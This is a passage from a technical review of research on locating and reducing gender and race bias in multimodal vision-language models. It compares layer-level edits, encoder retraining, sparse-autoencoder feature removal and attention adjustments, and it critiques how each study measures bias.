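| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.116 | 0.027 | 80.12 | 80.01 |

If the divergence uses natural logarithms, a fall from 0.116 to 0.027 is like going from a 74–26 gender split to a 62–38 split. Fairness on questions about race also rose in all four models, for example from 0.73 to 0.81 in Qwen2.5-VL-32B.

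RES-FAIR changes how the models answer these opinion questions. But the fair direction comes from activations that produce words like "equal" and "both", so adding it may only make those words more likely. The researchers checked for this with 20 questions about real average differences between women and men, such as muscle mass. The number of correct answers changed by no more than one in any model, so the models don't answer "equal" to everything. The results don't include a random direction as a control or a test of whether a model still calls a female doctor a nurse.

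### Which parts of the picture support a job label

Fewer studies examine answers about jobs. Ji, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Social Bias in LVLMs via Information Flow Analysis*, asked four LLaVA models questions such as "Is the main figure in this picture a nurse?" about photographs from FACET. They used gradients, which estimate how much a small change in an activation would change the answer, to find the most influential image positions in several intermediate layers. Then they gave the model only those positions and asked about the person's gender. Their score is higher when the positions used for the job question reveal less about gender.

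For each model, the study compared women and men in the 12 occupations with the largest gender gaps in accuracy. In all 48 comparisons, the gender that the model recognised more accurately also had the higher score. For example, LLaVA-1.5-13B was 30 percentage points more accurate for male electricians than for female ones, and the score for men was 0.39 higher. The models seem to rely more on gender-revealing parts of the picture, such as the face, when the person doesn't fit the stereotype.

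The agreement is striking, but the photographs of women and men were not matched. A close-up of a female electrician might make her face prominent and her tools hard to see, which could affect both the accuracy and the score. The score also counts some confused answers as fair, such as when the model agrees that the same person is both male and female. Ji and colleagues did not change the intermediate layers to test whether the gender information caused the errors.

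### Where the layer studies agree

Marin-Llobet et al. and Lan et al. both found that the output can be more biased than an earlier layer suggests. Both also changed gender-related answers by editing only the backbone's activations. Zhao et al. found that deeper language layers are usually more sensitive than the first, but in LLaVA-1.5-7B the sensitivity levels off after layer 10 and does not reverse in late layers.

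The studies agree less closely on depth than it first appears. Marin-Llobet and colleagues place the peak of the female lean at around layers 12 to 16 in the 28-layer Qwen models and layers 14 to 23 in the other two models, which have 32 layers. The peaks Lan and colleagues found are in the last ten layers. The same layer could count as late in one study and middle in another. The studies also measure different quantities: the effect of a gender word, the lean at image positions and the share of neutral opinions.

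The edits that worked were also made in different layers. Marin-Llobet and colleagues changed the image positions in the middle layers, where the model still draws on the picture, and found no effect from the same change later. RES-FAIR operates in the last ten layers because it changes the answer as it forms. The success of a late edit is therefore weak evidence of where the association formed, because the edit can correct what the model writes even if the association formed much earlier.

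## Is it enough to repair one component?

Repairing one component is sometimes enough to close the gap a study measures, but there is little evidence that it removes stereotypes from an LMM's answers. Most of the studies measure something else, such as how often a model gets a person's gender right. A successful repair is also weak evidence of where a bias began, because changing one part of a model can compensate for a bias in another.

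### Retraining one side at a time

The most direct test is *Freeze and Reveal*, which retrained one side of a model, froze the rest and measured how much the gender gap shrank. It treats the side whose retraining shrinks the gap most as the more biased one. The models tested were a small CLIP (ViT-B/32) and PaliGemma 2, an LMM whose language backbone the paper calls the "text encoder".

Their main method was counterfactual data augmentation, which trains a model on examples that go against a stereotype. The usual version swaps gendered words, so that "he is a doctor" also appears as "she is a doctor". The researchers instead used captioned celebrity portraits, which contain no information about jobs. They picked celebrities whose looks they classed as atypical for their gender, based on ratings for fringe, glasses, beard, smile and apparent age.

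The test, VisoGender, does involve jobs. In its occupation-object setting, the picture shows one person with an object. In its occupation-participant setting, it shows two people with different roles, such as a doctor and a patient. The model has to give the person's gender. If RA is its accuracy on men (m) or women (f), the gender gap is

$$GG=|RA_m-RA_f|$$

| Model | Side retrained | Accuracy, one person | Gap, one person | Accuracy, two people | Gap, two people |
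|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | None | 94% | 6 points | 56% | 30 points |
| CLIP | Text | 94% | 5 | 57% | 17 |
| CLIP | Image | 97% | 0 | 58% | 8 |
| CLIP | Both | 97% | 0 | 63% | 7 |
| PaliGemma 2 | None | 63% | 33 | 68% | 45 |
| PaliGemma 2 | Language backbone | 99% | 1 | 75% | 7 |
| PaliGemma 2 | Image encoder | 40% | 3 | 56% | 18 |
| PaliGemma 2 | Both | 97% | 1 | 81% | 10 |

(For the original CLIP with two people, the separate accuracies that the paper gives for men and women differ by 24 points, not 30.)

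Repairing the image side of CLIP nearly closes the gap. Similarly, blurring gender in the images helped GLIP more than blurring it in the text. In PaliGemma 2, however, the language backbone matters more.

The study includes all four conditions needed to check whether the effects of the repairs overlap. With two people in the picture, repairing CLIP's text side removed 13 points of the gap, repairing its image side removed 22, and repairing both removed 23. The separate effects add up to 35 points, which is more than the whole gap and 12 points more than the two repairs removed together, so 12 points overlap. Once the image side was repaired, repairing the text side removed only 1 more point. In PaliGemma 2, repairing both sides left a slightly larger gap than repairing the backbone alone.

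A small gap can also mean that the model has become equally bad at recognising women and men. Retraining PaliGemma 2's image encoder cut the one-person gap from 33 points to 3, but accuracy fell from 63% to 40%. Near-perfect accuracy also keeps the gap small. If the average accuracy is r, and r is at least one half, the gap can't exceed 2(1 − r), which is 2 points at 99%. The backbone repair may therefore have worked mainly by teaching PaliGemma 2 to name people's gender, which the portrait captions would do because they contain words such as "gentleman". Training on the same number of typical portraits would have been a good control, but the paper doesn't report doing this.

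The conclusion about CLIP is not consistent across methods, although the researchers describe it that way. They also tried a version of their method that trains on about a third of the portraits. With two people in the picture, this version left CLIP's gap almost unchanged when applied to the image side (29 points) and widened it when applied to the text side (37 points). Another method subtracts the weight changes that a model learns from stereotypical portraits. It reduced CLIP's accuracy to 46% or less in every condition. With two people in the picture, the gap was much smaller after repairing the text side (8 points) than after repairing the image side (33 points), but the text-repaired model was right only 6% of the time.

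The gender gap counts wrong gender labels, so a model that recognised every woman but called all the female doctors nurses would get a perfect score. To find stereotypes, the researchers would have to compare errors between occupations, for example by testing whether the model mistakes female doctors for men more often than it does female nurses.

### Does a successful repair reveal the source?

Retraining one component can offset a bias in another. Suppose the image encoder moves the vector for a picture of a female doctor 0.1 toward "nurse". If developers retrain only the backbone, it can learn to subtract 0.1 whenever the picture shows a woman. The stereotype would disappear from the answers, although the encoder would still encode it. A retrained encoder could also move women's vectors toward "doctor" to offset a stereotype in the backbone.

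The size of the retrained part also matters. *Freeze and Reveal* suggests that retraining PaliGemma 2's backbone had more effect than retraining its image encoder because the backbone has 2.5 billion parameters and the encoder 0.5 billion. If so, the result reflects the backbone's greater capacity to change and doesn't show that it is more biased. Training the same number of parameters in each part would make the comparison fairer.

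It is unclear whether tracing studies can identify good places to intervene. The only direct check found a correlation of 0.33 across six layers of LLaVA-1.5, an estimate too imprecise to settle the question.

### Switching off demographic features in CLIP

Retraining a whole encoder changes much more than its treatment of gender. *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* (February 2026) presents a more selective method, DebiasLens, which uses a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that rewrites a vector v as a longer list of features z, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the vector from them. In simplified form,

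$$z=\sigma\big(W_e(v-b_1)\big),\qquad \hat v=W_dz+b_2,\qquad L=\lVert v-\hat v\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$$

The first term of the loss L rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features at once. Each feature therefore tends to represent something specific, such as a beard. DebiasLens uses eight times as many features as the vector has numbers.

The autoencoder learns from portraits or captions without demographic labels. The researchers then use labels to look for features active in at least 90% of one group's examples but not in those of other groups. They set the strongest such feature for each group to zero and rebuild the vector. The repaired model uses a mix of 60% rebuilt vector and 40% original.

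They measured gender skew (0 for an even split) in the top 1,000 portraits that two CLIP models retrieved for four kinds of phrases.

| Model | Repair | Adjectives | Occupations | Activities | Stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | None | 21.9 | 33.5 | 19.8 | 32.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | Image | 14.2 | 21.5 | 20.0 | 18.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | Text | 7.1 | 16.2 | 14.2 | 8.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | Both | 11.1 | 19.4 | 18.0 | 10.3 |
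| ViT-L/14 | None | 19.9 | 31.5 | 23.2 | 30.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | Image | 12.0 | 20.4 | 17.2 | 11.2 |
| ViT-L/14 | Text | 16.3 | 27.6 | 26.9 | 21.2 |
| ViT-L/14 | Both | 16.2 | 25.1 | 19.9 | 24.2 |

The text repair works better in the smaller model and the image repair in the larger one, a ViT-L/14. The researchers suggest that the image side matters more when a model uses higher-resolution images, as the larger one does. But the two models also differ in size, and the text and image autoencoders were trained on different data, so their repairs may not be equally strong.

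Repairing both the image and text sides gave a result between those of the two single repairs in seven of eight comparisons, and a worse result than either in the eighth. This is surprising because the effects would multiply if each repair only shrank the gender component of its own vectors. For example, an image repair that kept 60% of the component and a text repair that kept 30% would together leave 18% of the gender effect on the similarity scores. The repairs must therefore do something else as well.

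A second repair could overcorrect, pushing a nearly balanced result toward the other gender. Skew would then rise, because it counts a lean toward either gender. Overcorrection may also explain why skew in ViT-B/16 rose from 7.1 to 13.2 when the researchers used only the rebuilt text vectors instead of the usual mixture.

The autoencoder may also reduce skew whichever features the researchers switch off. In ViT-B/16's image encoder, switching off gender features had no real advantage over switching off random ones, even with the usual mixture (13.9 against 14.1). A probe could still read gender from the repaired vectors with 95.2% accuracy, compared with 95.9% before the repair. Most of the improvement on the image side therefore seems to come from rebuilding the vectors rather than from removing gender. If so, the comparison between image and text repairs mainly shows which side benefits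 more from rebuilding.

Rebuilding also reduces accuracy. On ten easy object categories, applying the usual mixture to the image side reduced the smaller model's accuracy from 99.5% to 97.5%. Using only the rebuilt vectors reduced it to 59.1%.

### The same repair inside an LMM

The researchers also applied DebiasLens to the image encoders of two LMMs, LLaVA-1.5-7B and InternVL2-8B. They showed the models pictures of women and men and asked yes-or-no questions about each person's likely traits, skills and occupation. The bias score is the share of questions for which the probability of "yes" differed significantly between women and men. This comes much closer to measuring stereotypes than counting wrong gender labels, although the photographs were not matched. The table shows LLaVA's results and its score on MME, a general test of perception and reasoning.

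| Share of rebuilt vector | Occupations | Traits | Gendered traits | Skills | MME score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 35% | 70% | 75% | 71% | 1,440 |
| 60% | 32.5% | 55% | 54% | 62% | 1,454 |
| 100% | 22.5% | 55% | 58% | 29% | 1,152 |

At the recommended 60% strength, LLaVA kept its general ability, but its bias about occupations barely changed. If there were 40 occupations, as the percentages suggest, the number with a significant gender difference fell from 14 to 13. The full-strength repair lowered it to 9, but also lowered the MME score by a fifth. The repair worked better on InternVL2, where the overall bias score fell by 40% to 50% and the MME score by 4% at the recommended setting.

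It is less clear that the repair works by removing gender. Another test asked InternVL2 ambiguous questions about people, where the correct answer was that the picture didn't give enough information. Switching off gender features raised accuracy from 83.8% to 86.7% on questions about gender and from 43.1% to 47.5% on questions about age. Switching off age features instead gave 86.6% and 47.5%. With fully rebuilt vectors, the two sets of features gave identical results. Perhaps the altered vectors just make the model less certain about the picture's content, so it more often answers that there isn't enough information. A random control could have tested this, but the LMM results don't include one.

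Averaging CLIP's four gender heads had only a small effect overall, but the effect was clearly larger than that of a random control. This makes it better evidence about a component than a large effect that any disturbance might have caused.

### Does changing one side put image and text out of step?

Changing only one of CLIP's encoders could misalign its image and text vectors, and Zhang and colleagues argue that this is why many repairs reduce accuracy. Their joint method adds a small trained module after both frozen encoders. The module estimates the demographic part of each vector, aligns these parts between images and text, and subtracts them. During training, the researchers also swap the gender word in a caption and teach the module to treat both versions alike.

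They compared this with the text-only Bias Prompts method and with CLIP-clip, which deletes the same positions from image and text vectors. The table shows results for ViT-B/16 after training on FairFace portraits, with skew multiplied by 100.

| Repair | Gender skew, FairFace | Gender skew, FACET | ImageNet accuracy | Age skew, FairFace | ImageNet accuracy after age repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
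| None | 21.8 | 47.8 | 68.3% | 65.7 | 68.3% |
| Bias Prompts (text) | 16.1 | 46.0 | 65.1% | 77.7 | 66.4% |
| CLIP-clip (both) | 10.3 | 47.8 | 68.0% | 64.7 | 68.0% |
| Joint method (both) | 8.0 | 44.6 | 68.1% | 60.8 | 68.3% |

The text-only repair costs 3.2 points of accuracy and the joint method 0.3. But the methods differ in many other ways, and there is a mathematical reason to doubt that working on one side causes the loss. Let P be a projection that deletes a direction, such as gender, from a vector. For an image vector w and a caption vector t,

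$$w\cdot(Pt)=(Pw)\cdot(Pt)$$

Deleting the direction from the caption embeddings alone therefore ranks the captions for each image exactly as deleting it from both the caption and image embeddings would. Plain deletion can lower accuracy by removing useful information that the direction carried, but leaving the direction in the image embeddings doesn't lower it further. Bias Prompts adds a calibration step, so the equation doesn't apply to it exactly.

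The researchers' own results suggest that aligning the two sides matters only a little. Without the alignment step, the joint method's accuracy was 67.8% and its FairFace gender skew was 9.5. In a much larger CLIP model, ViT-H/14, repairing gender bias on the text side alone lowered accuracy by just 0.4 points.

Misalignment may matter more in an LMM because its frozen parts are still tuned to the old image vectors. This misalignment could explain why PaliGemma 2 did so badly after the researchers retrained only its image encoder.

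None of the repairs, including the joint method that worked so well on portraits, changed the skew much on FACET, which contains photographs of whole people in real settings.

### Repairs to the language side

An early attempt to repair an LMM's activations came from Ratzlaff, Olson and colleagues (2024), in *Debiasing Large Vision-Language Models by Ablating Protected Attribute Representations*. They wanted to stop LLaVA-1.5 from commenting on people's race or physical appearance when nobody had asked. They collected activations from about 1,000 examples that drew out such comments, subtracted the average for ordinary examples, and scaled the difference to length 1. The result is a direction u, which they removed from the activations r at every layer:

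$$r'=r-u\,(u\cdot r)$$

On ordinary photographs, mentions of race fell by 57% to 65%, depending on how the researchers counted them. GPT-4o judged that 64.5% of the descriptions matched the picture before the change and 64.3% after.

The score counts mentions of race, not stereotypes, so a model could stop writing "Black" and still describe Black people as less professional than others. The direction may also represent a tendency to mention race more than race itself, because the researchers found it by contrasting different kinds of responses. The words that became less likely included "Black" and "Asian", but also "coat", "professional" and "hair".

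FairLLaVA, a method Bhosale and colleagues designed for medical images, retrains the connector and small add-on modules in the backbone but keeps the image encoder frozen. A classifier learns to predict age, sex and race from the backbone's middle layer. Training then rewards the model for accurate reports and for activations that make the classifier fail. The table compares FairLLaVA with LLaVA-Rad, a similar model without this training, on chest X-ray reports. RadGraph-F1 compares the medical findings in each report with a radiologist's, GREEN penalises clinically important errors, and BLEU-4 compares the wording. The gaps are between the best- and worst-served groups.

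| Measure | Race gap | Age gap | Sex gap | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RadGraph-F1 | 6.2 → 3.5 | 20.0 → 5.6 | 2.2 → 0.5 | 29.8 → 28.5 |
| GREEN | 8.0 → 10.0 | 16.9 → 12.3 | 2.3 → 1.8 | 35.8 → 34.3 |
| BLEU-4 | 6.2 → 0.6 | 3.4 → 1.0 | 0.2 → 0.5 | 15.4 → 13.9 |

Most gaps shrank, for a small loss of overall quality. On a second X-ray collection, the gaps shrank only slightly and quality rose slightly.

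The paper's headline measure exaggerates some of these changes. It divides the overall score by one plus the gap, so when the gap is small, a slight change in it can shift the result a lot. For RadGraph-F1 compared by sex, the measure more than doubled, from 9.2 to 19.4, even though the gap shrank by less than 2 points and the overall score fell.

Bhosale and colleagues also compared patients from different groups who had the same diagnoses and similar X-rays, which is closer to the test for a biased association used here. In these pairs, the RadGraph-F1 gap fell from 13.7 to 6.7 for race but only from 17.9 to 16.9 for sex. The race result suggests that developers can reduce a model's dependence on demographic cues without changing the image encoder. But the study measured the quality of medical reports, so the result may not apply to stereotypes about jobs.

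### Making the words attend to the picture

Like RES-FAIR, ViD changes an LMM as it runs, without retraining. Zhao and colleagues (September 2026) assume that an LMM gets people's gender wrong because it relies too little on the image, a problem Chen and Li studied. ViD adjusts attention in the backbone so that text positions draw more on the image. It uses separate adjustment strengths for early, middle and late layers, and the late layers influenced the results most.

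The table shows bias scores (a score of 1 is best) on three datasets, followed by accuracy on POPE, a set of questions about whether an object is in the picture, and MMMU, which covers academic subjects.

| Model | FACET | MSCOCO | FairFace | POPE | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 0.927 → 0.993 | 0.671 → 0.998 | 0.966 → 0.980 | 82.6% → 83.1% | 32.4% → 31.8% |
| InstructBLIP | 0.890 → 0.981 | 0.925 → 0.999 | 0.975 → 0.984 | 81.5% → 80.7% | 29.4% → 28.7% |
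| Shikra | 0.918 → 0.890 | 0.938 → 0.940 | 0.599 → 0.878 | 81.7% → 79.8% | 26.9% → 26.7% |

Eight of nine scores improved, and general ability changed little. LLaVA's POPE accuracy stayed steady because it found fewer of the objects that were present (75.8%, down from 82.3%) but also reported fewer objects that were absent.

To calculate the bias score, a program searches each answer for words such as "woman" or "he" and compares the result with the person's label. Any female word makes the answer count as female, so a correct description of a man standing next to a woman would count as an error. An answer that says "nurse" without a gendered word doesn't count as naming a gender. If ViD made LLaVA describe a female doctor as "a woman working as a nurse", that answer would count as correct.

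Answers that avoid gender can also raise the score. The paper says it excludes them, but one of the attention patterns it tested scored 0.9994 with only 9 answers that named a gender. No share of 9 answers can equal 0.9994, so the score seems to count answers that name no gender as correct. ViD's improvement holds even if all such answers are counted as errors. On 5,000 FACET pictures, the ordinary LLaVA made about 363 errors. With attention directed from text to image, it made about 46 errors and named no gender in 209 cases, which would total only about 255 errors.

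ViD therefore probably makes LLaVA better at recognising gender, but relying more on the picture could make its guesses about people's jobs either more or less stereotyped.

### Do repairs hold up under one protocol?

Each of these studies chose its own data, score and baseline, whereas *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) compares many methods under the same conditions. It tests whether a repair narrows the accuracy gap between two groups without making the model worse for either. Its tasks include recognising wavy hair in women and men, so it measures unequal accuracy rather than stereotyped associations.

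They tested two methods that adjust CLIP's vectors, FairerCLIP and SFID. Each cell shows accuracy, then the gap between groups in percentage points.

| Task | Groups compared | CLIP | FairerCLIP | SFID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wavy hair (CelebA) | Gender | 74.1%, 16.0 | 73.8%, 15.6 | 72.1%, 13.7 |
| Gender (UTKFace) | Race | 96.7%, 1.9 | 96.8%, 1.7 | 96.7%, 1.6 |
| Ethnicity (FairFace) | Gender | 57.4%, 0.3 | 56.8%, 0.9 | 52.7%, 2.4 |
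| Visible face (FACET) | Gender | 33.1%, 7.1 | 33.2%, 6.3 | 33.3%, 7.4 |

The improvements are small and inconsistent. SFID's largest improvement, on wavy hair, came from lower accuracy for both groups, with a bigger drop for the group on which CLIP had been more accurate.

Tan and colleagues also trained ordinary image classifiers and found that few debiasing methods beat carefully tuned standard training. Randomly distorting the training pictures was the only method that improved accuracy for both groups on all seven datasets. By the researchers' own figures, the gap between groups widened on five of the seven, although they describe the result as a gain in fairness too.

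One of Tan and colleagues' methods, DFR, retrains only a network's last layer, so it comes close to testing whether repairing one component is enough. On Waterbirds, where the bias comes from backgrounds, DFR raised accuracy from 85.6% to 89.8% and halved the gap. The gap shrank on only one of the six datasets about people, by 0.02 points. When the researchers chose DFR's settings, it appeared to harm neither group on any of the seven datasets, but on new test pictures it was harmless to both groups on only two. They suspect that false links to a background are easier to remove than differences between social groups, and they advise against relying on Waterbirds to judge fairness.

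The study measured 12 LMMs as released and did not try to repair any of them. Larger versions were not reliably fairer. The average gap for Qwen2.5-VL was 2.9 points with 7 billion parameters, 7.7 with 32 billion and 3.4 with 72 billion. Switching to another model family usually made more difference than switching to a larger model, but families differ in their image encoders, connectors, backbones and training data all at once, so the comparison can't show which of these to change.
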